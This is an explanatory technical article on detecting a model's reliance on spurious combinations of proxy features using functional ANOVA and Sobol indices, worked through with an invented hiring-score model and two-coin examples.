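# Detecting a model's reliance on spurious feature combinations with functional ANOVA and Sobol indices

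## What is a spurious conjunction, and why can testing one feature at a time miss it?

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits a function of several inputs into pieces: one for each input alone, one for each pair, one for each triple, and so on up to the full set. Sobol indices, named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol', give each piece's share of the total variation in the function's output. Engineers have long used them to find out which uncertain quantities most affect the result of a simulation. Machine learning researchers now apply them to trained models, and one possible use is to detect models that give right answers for wrong reasons.

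*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. One example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails when they stand somewhere else. Another is a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and did reasonably well because some hospitals see more pneumonia than others. Both models relied mostly on a single incidental feature. Reliance on a combination of incidental features is harder to find when none of them has much effect alone.

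### Cues, proxies and who decides which is which

A feature is any property that can vary between inputs, such as the background of a photograph, a word in a CV, or a column in a table. An intended cue is a feature that the model's designers or users accept as a proper reason for the output. A proxy feature is associated with the label or an intended cue in the data, but is not a proper reason for the output. A model takes a shortcut when its output depends on proxies when it should depend on intended cues.

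Whether a feature is a proxy depends on the task, and nothing inside the model marks it as one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. The lake behind a bird is spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, but if the task is to classify the same photographs by habitat, the lake is relevant and the bird's characteristics are spurious. Geirhos and colleagues similarly concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Somebody who knows the task therefore has to say which features are acceptable, whatever an auditor computes.

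*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that formal definitions remain unsettled. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a precise one, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the target during training but none once the model is in use. This definition fits the metal token better than it fits hiring. Suppose applicants from one postcode really do stay longer in the job, and continue to do so after the model is in use. The postcode stays predictive, so it does not count as spurious under this definition, yet an employer may still refuse to accept it as a reason for a hiring decision. The task-based definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* covers this case because it includes correlations that exist in the world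 as well as those that careless data collection creates.

A spurious conjunction is a set of proxy features that changes the output only, or mainly, when all of them occur together.

### A hiring score

Take an invented model that scores job applicants by the formula

f = C + P1·P2·P3

C, the intended cue, is 1 if the applicant passed a skills test and 0 otherwise. The proxies P1, P2 and P3 are postcode group, employment gap and college type. Each is 1 for the value that the score can reward and 0 otherwise, and an applicant "has" a proxy if it is 1. The product P1P2P3 is 1 only for applicants who have all three.

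| Proxies the applicant has | Score if test failed | Score if test passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Any one | 0 | 1 |
| Any two | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 2 |

An applicant who failed the test but has all three proxies ends up level with one who passed it and has none.

Suppose an auditor has query access to the model, so they can submit any applicant, real or invented, and read the score, but cannot look inside the model. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) calls a model that can only be queried this way a black box. The obvious test is to change one feature of an applicant and see whether the score changes. This test is appealing because, as *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) explains, any change in the output must come from the one factor that changed.

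The auditor starts with an applicant who has no proxies, then tests the postcode, the employment feature and the college type by switching each on its own. None of them changes the score, so the auditor would naturally conclude that the model ignores all three. If the applicant had already had two of the proxies, switching on the third would have added a full point, as much as passing the skills test.

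There are eight possible proxy profiles and twelve ways to move between them by changing a single proxy. Only the three changes into or out of the profile with all three proxies affect the score. An auditor who tests one change at a time will see all three effects when starting from an applicant with all three proxies, but none when starting from an applicant with no proxies. The audit's result therefore depends on the starting applicant, and an "ordinary" applicant is a poor choice if the combination is unusual.

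The problem gets worse quickly as the number of features grows. With ten yes-or-no features, changing one at a time from a single baseline reaches only 11 of the 1,024 possible profiles. For continuous inputs, Saltelli and colleagues show that moving half a side from the centre of a cube, along one axis at a time, reaches the faces but never the corners, where conjunctions are found. The points reached all lie on a sphere inside the cube, and in ten dimensions that sphere fills only about a quarter of one percent of the space. In *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024) report that operations research analysts also mostly vary factors singly, and may overlook factors that alter the best plan only when they change together.

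### Averages, and a rule that defeats them

The auditor could compare groups instead of altering one applicant. The conditional expectation of the score given P1 = 1 is the average score among all applicants who have the first proxy, whatever their other features. Suppose the four features are independent and each equals 1 with probability 0.5. Applicants without the first proxy average 0.5, because half of them passed the test. Applicants with it average 0.75, because a quarter of them also have the other two proxies and get the extra point. The gap is also 0.25 for each of the other proxies.

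So an AND rule does show up in single-feature averages, which the test on one applicant missed. What the averages fail to show is that it is an AND. Consider a second score:

g = C + (P1 + P2 + P3)/4 − 1/4

Under g, each proxy adds a quarter of a point to the score of every applicant who has it, regardless of the other proxies. The single-feature averages of g equal those of f for both the skills test and the proxies. But the postcode matters for every applicant under g, while under f it matters only for the quarter of applicants who have both other proxies. The difference between f and g is interaction, the part of a joint effect that no sum of effects of smaller sets of features reproduces.

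The parity of a set of features, called exclusive-or when there are two, is 1 when an odd number of them are present and 0 when the number is even. Suppose the product in f is replaced by the parity of the three proxies. With fair coins, exactly half of the applicants who have the first proxy have an odd number in total, and so do exactly half of those who lack it, so the gap between the two averages is zero. Knowing two of the proxies does not help either, because the result still depends on the third. But switching any single proxy on or off changes any applicant's score by a full point.

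| How the proxies enter the score | Effect of switching on one proxy for an applicant with none | Gap between average scores with and without that proxy |
|---|---|---|
| AND of all three | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sum, a quarter point each | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Parity of all three | 1 | 0 |

The two ways of testing one feature at a time fail on different kinds of rule. Parity is the extreme case of an effect that comparing averages cannot detect, though it is not strictly a spurious conjunction, because changing one proxy is enough to change the output. The cancellation also depends on how common the proxies are. If each occurs in 30% of applicants instead of half, the average output differs by 0.16 between applicants with and without a given proxy. Exact cancellation should be rare in real data, but a gap small enough to overlook is more likely.

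Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, built their central example on this rule. A classifier accepts black men and white women and rejects everybody else. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so it looks fair on each attribute even though it accepts no black women. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard learning methods to real datasets. Later experiments, summarised in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), found that common fairness algorithms often satisfy their constraints on single attributes while substantially violating them for intersectional subgroups. These studies examine how a classifier treats groups of people rather than which inputs it uses, but the same arithmetic hides the problem in both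 cases.

Parity shortcuts can also arise without anyone designing a model to use them. In a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, the training images showed stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. If the four positions are equally common, neither height nor side alone predicts the shape, but together they predict it perfectly. A small fully connected network learned the position rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. Networks do not always learn parity rules, however. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a two-layer network whose true task is an exclusive-or favors a simple spurious feature over the exclusive-or when that feature's correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

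### Explaining one decision and describing a model

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as a particular applicant's score, whereas a global description covers the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, make the same distinction in sensitivity analysis, the general study of how a model's inputs influence its output. Local methods examine a single location in the input space, while global methods vary the inputs together and treat them as random quantities with a distribution.

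Local explanations of the same model can all be correct and still seem to contradict each other. For an applicant who failed the test and has all three proxies, removing any one proxy takes the score from 1 to 0, so each appears to account for the entire score. For an applicant with no proxies, a local explanation gives no hint that the conjunction exists. An auditor who reads explanations one by one has to come across the right applicants and recognise what they have in common. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) criticise a similar practice in medical imaging in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. Analysts usually inspect heat maps image by image and assume that a human can see the misleading cue, but some cues, such as traces of a patient's sex in a brain scan, are not visible to clinicians. They propose aggregating the maps over the dataset and testing the result for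 a shortcut.

Sobol indices use variance, the average squared distance from the mean, to describe how much the output differs across the population. If the hiring score were C alone and half the applicants passed, the mean would be 0.5, every applicant's score would differ from it by 0.5, and the variance would be 0.25. Variance-based methods then measure how much of this variance would disappear, on average, if a given feature were fixed.

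Rare cases have little effect on a global measure. If each proxy occurs independently in one applicant in ten, all three occur together in one in a thousand. The conjunction then contributes almost nothing to the variance of the score, even though it adds a full point to the score of any applicant who has all three.

### From engineering models to machine learning

The analysis of variance began with designed experiments. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (2012) traces it to Fisher and Mackenzie in 1923, who divided the variance of a quantity among combinations of experimental factors, each with a finite number of settings. Wassily Hoeffding usually gets credit for extending the idea from finite grids to general functions. In *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948), he studied statistics that average a function over all selections of a fixed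 number of observations. However, Fisher and van Zwet (2005), in *Wassily Hoeffding*, place the explicit decomposition that now bears his name in an unpublished paper of 1961.

Sobol' came to the same decomposition through work on numerical integration, which *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) dates to 1969. He later applied it to sensitivity in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990, published in English in 1993), which proved the decomposition theorem and gave a random-sampling algorithm for estimating a function's sensitivity to any group of variables, such as the features in a conjunction. Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026), in *Ilya M. Sobol’ (1926–2025)*, describe the motivating question as how much of the uncertainty in a model's output each uncertain input causes. Engineers and environmental scientists needed the answer for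 many models, and some of the first sensitivity software came from nuclear waste management.

Machine learning developed largely apart from this field and, according to Scholbeck and colleagues, reinvented some of its tools under other names. They argue for joining the two fields because a trained model is a system with inputs and outputs like any other. As with an engineering simulator, one can run a neural network as often as the computing budget allows, but reading its internals seldom explains the result. Variance-based methods need only the inputs and outputs of those runs, and they do not assume that effects are linear or additive. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) treats Sobol indices as global explanations of surrogate models, which are faster, learned approximations of expensive simulations. *FACE* (2025) uses the indices to rank the visual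 concepts behind an image classifier's predictions, because earlier work had found that they identified important concepts better than a rival method.

The classical decomposition requires independent inputs. Engineers can often meet this requirement when they choose the range of each input, but the features in hiring data are already correlated. A proxy may be predictive because it correlates with the intended cue.

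## How does functional ANOVA divide a model's variance?

An auditor with query access can make the inputs independent by inventing applicants and drawing each feature separately from a distribution the auditor chooses. The model is then a fixed function f of d random inputs x₁, x₂, …, and its output is a random number with a mean and a variance. Functional ANOVA divides up this variance. The ANOVA taught in statistics courses is instead a test for differences between group means, as *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) points out.

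### From the mean upwards

The construction uses only conditional expectations. For a set T of inputs, E[f | X_T] is the average output when the inputs in T are fixed at given values and the others vary. It equals the overall mean when T is empty and f itself when T contains every input.

The first component is the mean, f₀ = E[f]. Then each single input gets a component of its own:

f₁ = E[f | x₁] − f₀

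The component for x₁ is the average output at a given value of x₁ minus the overall mean. In the hiring example, the output averaged 0.75 for applicants with the proxy and 0.5 for those without it. The overall mean was 0.625, so the proxy's component is +0.125 for applicants who have it and −0.125 for those who don't.

The component for a pair is the average output with both inputs known, minus everything that the smaller components already account for:

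f₁₂ = E[f | x₁, x₂] − f₁ − f₂ − f₀

Writing out f₁ and f₂ turns this into

f₁₂ = E[f | x₁, x₂] − E[f | x₁] − E[f | x₂] + E[f]

The mean returns with a plus sign because both single-input averages contain it, so subtracting the two of them removes it once too often. The same correction happens with three inputs. There one takes the average with all three known, subtracts the three pair averages, adds back the three single averages and subtracts the mean. For a set S of any size the formula is

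f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) E[f | X_T], summed over every subset T of S

where |S| is the number of inputs in S, and T runs from the empty set up to S itself. Ferrere and colleagues state this as a theorem for independent inputs and credit it to Hoeffding and the statistician Charles Stone. Adding up all 2^d components gives back f exactly, because the component for the full set of inputs is whatever the smaller ones leave over.

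Sobol' derived the same components by writing the function as a sum of standard building blocks, then grouping the blocks that involve the same inputs. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* calls this "synthesis", in contrast to Hoeffding's "analysis". When every input is a fair coin, the natural blocks are parities, written here as +1 for even and −1 for odd. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) show in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* that their more general construction reduces to these parities in this case, so each component is a single number multiplied by a single parity. They also warn against forcing other data into this form, because splitting a category such as college type into several yes-or-no columns creates fictitious interactions between the columns.

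### Why the variances add up

Functional ANOVA writes a function as a sum of smaller functions, called components. When the inputs are independent, the components are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the whole function. Most other ways of writing a function as a sum produce correlated parts, so their variances don't add up to the total. The proof that the ANOVA components are uncorrelated takes two steps.

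We first show that each component averages to zero over any one of its inputs while the others stay fixed. Suppose we average f₁₂ over x₂. Since x₂ has the same distribution whatever x₁ is, averaging E[f | x₁, x₂] gives E[f | x₁], which cancels the second term of the formula. Averaging E[f | x₂] gives E[f], which cancels the last term. For larger sets, the term for each subset without x₂ cancels the averaged term for the same subset plus x₂, which has the opposite sign.

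Now take two different sets of inputs. At least one input must belong to one set and not to the other. The proof in *On the separability of multivariate functions* (2013) multiplies the two components and averages the product over that input first. The component that lacks the input does not change, and the other averages to zero, so the product averages to zero as well. Components with this property are called orthogonal. All the covariances vanish, and

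Var(f) = Σ Var(f_S), summed over every non-empty set S

The first step requires x₁ and x₂ to be independent. If they were correlated, people with different values of x₁ would have different distributions of x₂, so no single average over x₂ would produce the cancellation for all of them. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that the components are then no longer orthogonal and the variance identity fails.

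### The family of Sobol indices

The Sobol index of a set S, written Sob(S), is Var(f_S) divided by Var(f). When S contains a single input, Sob(S) is called the first-order index. The other common indices are sums of Sobol indices over different collections of sets.

| Index of a set S | Sum of Sob(T) over | For inputs 1 and 2 in a model with three inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol index, Sob(S) | T = S only | Sob(12) |
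| Closed index, Clo(S) | every non-empty T contained in S | Sob(1) + Sob(2) + Sob(12) |
| Total index, Tot(S) | every T that shares at least one input with S | everything except Sob(3) |
| Superset index, Sup(S) | every T that contains all of S | Sob(12) + Sob(123) |

For a single input, the closed index equals the first-order index and the superset index equals the total index. Names vary between papers. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* calls the closed and total indices "lower" and "upper" and mostly does not divide them by the total variance. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) compares the lower index to belief and the upper index to plausibility in the theory of evidence. The lower index counts only the variance from effects that involve no inputs outside the set, while the upper index counts the variance from every effect that involves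 at least one input in the set.

The closed and total indices can also be interpreted without computing components. Clo(S) is the variance of E[f | X_S] divided by the total variance, which is the share of variance that learning the inputs in S would remove on average. Tot(S) is the share that would remain after learning every input except those in S, so the closed index of a set and the total index of all the other inputs add up to 1. According to *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (Mazo, 2024), analysts usually use the closed indices of single inputs to find the input most worth learning, and total indices to find inputs that they can safely fix at an arbitrary value.

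An auditor who wants to know whether a model ignores postcode needs the total index, which is zero exactly when the output does not depend on the input, apart from cases that have probability zero. A closed index of zero is weaker evidence. Under the parity rule with fair coins, every single proxy has a closed index of zero even though switching any of them changes the score. The superset index is more directly relevant to conjunctions because it counts only effects that involve every feature in a set. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* attributes it to the statistician Giles Hooker, who used it in 2004 to measure the effect of dropping every interaction that contains a given set from a black-box function.

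Closed indices are easier to obtain than Sobol indices of larger sets, so it is useful to be able to calculate one from the other. Because a closed index is a sum over subsets, the alternating formula for components applies here too:

Sob(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) Clo(T), summed over every non-empty subset T of S

For three inputs this is

Sob(123) = Clo(123) − Clo(12) − Clo(13) − Clo(23) + Clo(1) + Clo(2) + Clo(3)

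Some papers give an incorrect version of this formula. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) subtracts the closed indices of all the smaller subsets and adds nothing back. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which has no interactions, and the inputs are independent fair coin flips. The closed index is 1 for all three inputs together, 2/3 for each pair and 1/3 for each single input. The full formula correctly gives a three-way interaction of 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The shorter one gives 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, which is impossible for a share of variance. The mistake probably comes from confusing closed indices with Sobol indices, which can correctly be subtracted this way. The two kinds of index are equal for single inputs, so the formulas agree for pairs and the error appears only with three or more inputs. The paper's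 heat maps show first-order and total indices, so the error does not affect them.

### Mean dimension

A model with ten inputs has 1,023 Sobol indices. Mean dimension reduces them to one number, the average order of the components weighted by their share of the variance:

mean dimension = Σ |S| Sob(S)

Sobol indices are never negative and sum to 1, so they behave like probabilities. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo, 2022) uses this to describe the mean dimension as the expected size of a randomly picked set of inputs, where each set's probability is its Sobol index. The mean dimension is 1 for a model that only adds up separate effects of its inputs, and d for a model whose entire variance comes from one interaction among all d inputs.

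*Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* explains that the mean dimension can be calculated from just the d total indices, one for each input, instead of all the Sobol indices. A component with three inputs contributes to the total index of each of them, so the sum of the total indices counts it three times, which is the weight it needs in the mean dimension.

Models with different interactions can have the same mean dimension. Suppose 98% of one model's variance comes from single features and 2% from a three-way interaction, while another model has 96% from single features and 4% from pairs. Both have a mean dimension of 1.04. An older summary, the effective dimension, is 3 for the first model and 2 for the second. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* defines it as the smallest order at which the components up to that order account for a set share of the variance,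 typically 99%. According to the same paper, mean dimension is still preferable for most purposes because it is much easier to estimate and has finer resolution. For example, two functions with an effective dimension of 2 might have mean dimensions of 1.03 and 1.05. An auditor can't determine from either number which features interact.

### A worked example with two coins

Suppose three models each take two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first model returns x₁ + x₂. The second returns x₁ AND x₂, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The third returns x₁ XOR x₂ (exclusive-or), which is 1 only if the inputs differ.

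The AND model outputs 1 in one case out of four, so its mean is 1/4. The average output rises to 1/2 when x₁ is 1 and falls to 0 when x₁ is 0, so f₁ is +1/4 or −1/4. The same holds for f₂. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and the mean, f₁ and f₂ add up to 3/4, which leaves 1/4 for f₁₂. The same calculation for the other three cases gives an f₁₂ of +1/4 when the inputs match and −1/4 when they differ. Since f₁, f₂ and f₁₂ are always 1/4 away from zero, each has a variance of 1/16. These variances add up to 3/16, which is the variance of an output that is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise.

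| | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean f₀ | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| f₁ | x₁ − ½ | ½(x₁ − ½) | 0 |
| f₂ | x₂ − ½ | ½(x₂ − ½) | 0 |
| f₁₂ | 0 | (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) | −2(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) |
| Variance of f | 1/2 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| First-order (and closed) index of each input | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Total index of each input | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Sobol (and superset) index of the pair | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
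| Closed (and total) index of the pair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean dimension | 1 | 4/3 | 2 |

Only a third of an AND rule's variance is in the interaction, even though neither input can make the output 1 without the other. AND is the product x₁x₂, and people often use products to represent interactions. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) explains that a product is a pure interaction only if its inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero. Here both means are 1/2, so knowing that x₁ is 1 raises the expected output, and the decomposition assigns that rise to x₁ alone.

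*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) observes that AND and OR are both XOR with single-input effects added. AND is half the sum x₁ + x₂ minus half of XOR, and OR is half the sum plus half of XOR. Their interaction components differ only in sign, which doesn't affect variance, so AND and OR have identical Sobol indices when the inputs are fair coin flips. An auditor who finds a third of the variance in each component therefore has to look at the interaction component, or query a few cases, to learn whether the model requires both proxies or either one is enough.

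### What the indices depend on

The mathematical conditions are mild apart from independence. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) allows the inputs to be numbers, images or sounds, and requires only that the user choose a distribution for them under which the output has a finite mean square. Any model with a bounded output, such as a probability, meets this condition. The variance must also be greater than zero, or there is nothing to divide. Mazo proposes avoiding the need for independence by defining total indices first, for any distribution, and deriving the other indices from them by alternating sums. However, Mazo concedes that being able to split a quantity this way does not make the pieces meaningful.

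A model's Sobol indices depend on the distribution of its inputs, which is easy to overlook because papers often speak of "the" Sobol indices of a model. Suppose both inputs in the example equal 1 nine times out of ten instead of half the time. The interaction's share of the variance falls from 33% to about 5% for AND, and from 100% to about 22% for XOR, although neither rule has changed. Only the sum has zero interaction under every independent distribution. Mazo gives an extreme case, the function sin(x₁) + x₂x₃. If x₁ takes only the values −π, 0 and π, and x₂ is either 1 or −1 with x₃ always equal to −x₂, the output is always −1 and no input matters.

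An auditor has no obvious choice of distribution. In *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024) did not know the true input distribution of their networks, so they estimated mean dimension on inputs generated by fair coin flips. This takes little compute and makes different networks comparable, but the inputs may look nothing like those the network will receive in use. Fumagalli and colleagues include a decomposition that instead sets all removed features to fixed baseline values. For the AND rule with a baseline of two zeros, the single-input components vanish and only the interaction remains; with a baseline of two ones, each input has an effect of its own. The components therefore depend on the baseline, just as the results of changing one proxy at a time depended on the starting applicant and misled the auditor.

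The division of variance also depends on which output is analyzed. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and an employer accepts only applicants whose score, x₁ + x₂, reaches 2. The score has no interaction, but the decision is x₁ AND x₂, and a third of its variance comes from the interaction.

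## What does a conjunction look like in the Sobol indices?

If a model raises an applicant's score only when three proxies occur together, and each proxy occurs in half of the applicants, the three-way Sobol index is only one seventh. Single features and pairs account for the other six sevenths of the variance. This split changes a great deal when the proxies become rarer or more common.

### The indices of an AND rule

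Suppose a model has k independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It returns their product, which is 1 only if all k features are present. To find the components, write each feature as its mean plus its deviation from the mean, xᵢ = p + (xᵢ − p), and multiply out the k brackets. Each term of the result takes the deviation from some brackets and the constant p from the others. The term that takes the deviations of the features in a set S is

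f_S = p^(k−|S|) × the product of (xᵢ − p) over all i in S

This term depends only on the features in S and averages to zero over any one of them, so it is the functional ANOVA component of S. Each deviation has variance p(1 − p), which gives

Var(f_S) = p^(2(k−|S|)) × (p(1 − p))^|S| = p^(2k) × ((1 − p)/p)^|S|

*Higher order Sobol' indices* (2013) gives the rule for products of independent factors. The variance component for a set S of factors is the product of the variances of the factors in S and the squared means of the others, so a factor's importance depends on the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean. For a binary feature that is present with probability p, the square of that ratio is (1 − p)/p, which is 9 for a feature that one applicant in ten has and 1/9 for a feature that nine in ten have.

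The output is 1 with probability p^k, so its total variance is p^k(1 − p^k). Dividing by this gives the Sobol index:

Sob(S) = p^(k−|S|) × (1 − p)^|S| / (1 − p^k)

The numerator is the probability that an applicant lacks the features in S and has all the others. The denominator is the probability that an applicant lacks at least one feature. For an AND rule, the Sobol index of a set is therefore the proportion of failing applicants who lack exactly that set of features. The total index of a single feature is the proportion of failing applicants who lack it, whatever else they lack. Both results hold even if the features have different probabilities.

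At p = 1/2 there are 2^k − 1 equally likely ways for the AND to fail, so every non-empty set of features has the same index, 1/(2^k − 1). That is 1/7 for three features. For ten features it is 1/1,023, and the single features and pairs together account for only 5.4% of the variance, so an auditor who stops at pairs would miss nearly all of it.

### Common and rare features

Ferrere and colleagues point out that binary inputs in practice rarely behave like independent fair coins. The indices of a three-way AND at three values of p show how much this matters.

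| Three-way AND | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that all three features are present | 0.1% | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| Sobol index of each single feature | 0.9% | 14.3% | 29.9% |
| Sobol index of each pair | 8.1% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Sobol index of all three | 73.0% | 14.3% | 0.4% |
| Total index of each feature | 90.1% | 57.1% | 36.9% |
| Mean dimension | 2.70 | 1.71 | 1.11 |

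When each feature occurs in 90% of applicants, most of those who fail the rule lack just one feature. The model then behaves almost like a sum of three separate penalties, and the three-way index is close to zero. When each feature occurs in 10% of applicants, most applicants lack all three, and the three-way index is 73%. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* gives a formula for the mean dimension of a product, which simplifies to k(1 − p)/(1 − p^k) for an AND rule on k features that each occur with probability p.

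Swapping "present" and "absent" for every feature turns an AND into an OR with its output reversed, and reversing the output doesn't change the variances. An OR of three features that each occur in 10% of applicants therefore has the same indices as the AND in the p = 0.9 column.

Parity responds to p in the opposite way. At p = 0.5, the three-way interaction accounts for all of its variance. If each feature occurs in 10% of applicants, parity's three-way index falls to 6.3% and each feature's individual index is about 20%. Parity therefore has a larger three-way index than AND at p = 0.5 but a smaller one at p = 0.1. An auditor can't identify either rule from the size of the three-way index without accounting for how common the features are.

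Many features are graded rather than binary. Suppose a model multiplies three scores that are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, proved that for functions of this kind, replacing fair coin flips with such scores divides a component's variance by 3 for every feature in it. The three-way index of the product falls from 14.3% to 2.7%, and each single feature's index rises to 24.3%.

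Researchers can go wrong by treating a product term's coefficient as the size of the interaction. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* describes an earlier test of random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, on simulated genetic data. The test's designs included an "interaction only" design, with just the product of two markers, and a "synergistic" design, which added a separate effect for each marker. After decomposition, the interaction was equally strong in every design that had one, but the single-marker effects were three times as strong in the synergistic design as in the "interaction only" design. This suggests that random forests more readily recover an interaction of a given strength when its markers have strong effects of their own, whereas the earlier test had suggested that they are poor at learning interactions.

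### The hiring score

The score f = C + P1·P2·P3 adds a skills test C to an AND of three proxies. When each of the four features equals 1 with probability 1/2, the variance of f is 23/64. The skills test contributes 16/64, and each of the seven non-empty sets of proxies contributes 1/64.

| Part of the score | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Skills test | 69.6% |
| Each proxy alone | 4.3% |
| Each pair of proxies | 4.3% |
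| All three proxies | 4.3% |
| Everything involving proxies | 30.4% |

Each proxy has a first-order index of 4.3% and a total index of 17.4%. An auditor who looked only at first-order indices, or only at the three-way index, would find nothing above 4.3% apart from the skills test, even though the conjunction accounts for seven times as much of the variance.

Real models may contain several overlapping conjunctions. Any function of binary features is a weighted sum of AND terms, and Grabisch and Labreuche use this to show that, with fair coins, the component of a set combines the weights of every AND term that contains the set. These weights can cancel. For example, a model might add one point for having all three proxies but deduct half a point for having the first two. An applicant with the first two proxies then loses half a point without the third and gains half a point with it, so the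 effect averages to zero over the third proxy. The Sobol indices of P1, of P2 and of the pair are all zero, even though the model contains an AND of exactly that pair.

### Measuring the proxies as a group

An auditor who has already sorted the features into proxies and intended cues can avoid these problems by treating the proxies as one group. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish a group's joint effect, which is everything its members contribute together, from its interaction effect, which subtracts the contributions of smaller sets. To learn how much the proxies matter, the auditor needs the joint effect first.

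Three models illustrate the group indices. The first is the hiring score f, and the second is the additive score g, in which each proxy is worth a quarter of a point. The third, h, is a yes-or-no rule that accepts anyone who passed the skills test or has all three proxies. All features are fair coin flips.

| What the auditor wants to know | Quantity for the proxy group | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
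| Does the output depend on the proxies at all? | Total index | 30.4% | 15.8% | 22.2% |
| How much do the proxies explain without other features? | Closed index | 30.4% | 15.8% | 11.1% |
| How much of that comes from combinations of proxies? | Closed index minus the sum of first-order indices | 17.4% | 0% | 6.3% |
| How much comes from proxies combined with intended cues? | Total index minus closed index | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |

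The closed index includes every effect that involves only proxies, so it captures a conjunction however p spreads it across single features, pairs and triples. Subtracting the first-order indices then distinguishes f from g, even though their single-feature averages are identical. The difference is a lower bound on the conjunction's share of variance, because an AND also produces first-order effects. In f the conjunction accounts for 30.4% of the variance, but its interactions account for only 17.4%.

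The total index is also needed, because a conjunction may interact with an intended cue. Under h, having all three proxies makes no difference to an applicant who passed the test. Half of the proxies' influence is therefore interaction with the test, which the closed index excludes. A more extreme model adds a point for the conjunction if the applicant passed and deducts one if the applicant failed. The average effect of the proxies is then zero, so their closed index is zero, but their total index is 21.9%.

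The gap between the total and closed indices can also show that a list of proxies is incomplete. If the auditor of f lists only P1 and P2, the group has a closed index of 13.0% and a total index of 26.1%. The gap of 13.0% shows that these two features interact with something outside the group. Here it is the third proxy, but an interaction with the skills test could have produced the same gap, so the auditor would have to look further.

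The total index of the proxies is 1 minus the closed index of the intended cues, so the gap between the proxies' total and closed indices is 1 minus the sum of the two groups' closed indices. The auditor can estimate those two closed indices directly, without estimating the index of every subset, although the number of queries depends on how small the indices are.

### Rare triggers

If each proxy occurs in one applicant in ten instead of one in two, the whole proxy group explains only 0.4% of the variance of the hiring score, and each proxy's total index is slightly less than 0.4%.

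A rule that adds *a* points with probability *q* has variance *a*²*q*(1 − *q*), so for rare rules the variance is roughly proportional to *q*. The conjunction would have to be worth almost 16 points to contribute as much variance as the one-point skills test. An audit that ignores every effect below 1% of variance would miss the conjunction.

Within the proxy group, 97% of the variance is in interactions, which still fits the pattern of an AND of rare features. But this percentage is a ratio of two very small numbers, which are hard to estimate. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* shows the problem in an image classifier with 784 pixels as inputs. The mean dimension cannot exceed 784, but for one output that hardly varied under artificial images, the estimate was 936 with one way of generating images and 4,109 with another. *Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices*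 (2012) offers an estimator designed for small indices, and in its tests accuracy improved most for the smallest ones.

A simpler remedy is to make the rare features common. The auditor can invent applicants who have each proxy with probability one half, which brings the proxy group back to 30.4% of variance. The indices then describe how the model behaves on invented applicants, not how much the conjunction affects real ones. That is acceptable if the auditor wants to know whether the model contains the rule. To find out how often the rule affects real applicants, the auditor can count how many of them have all three proxies.

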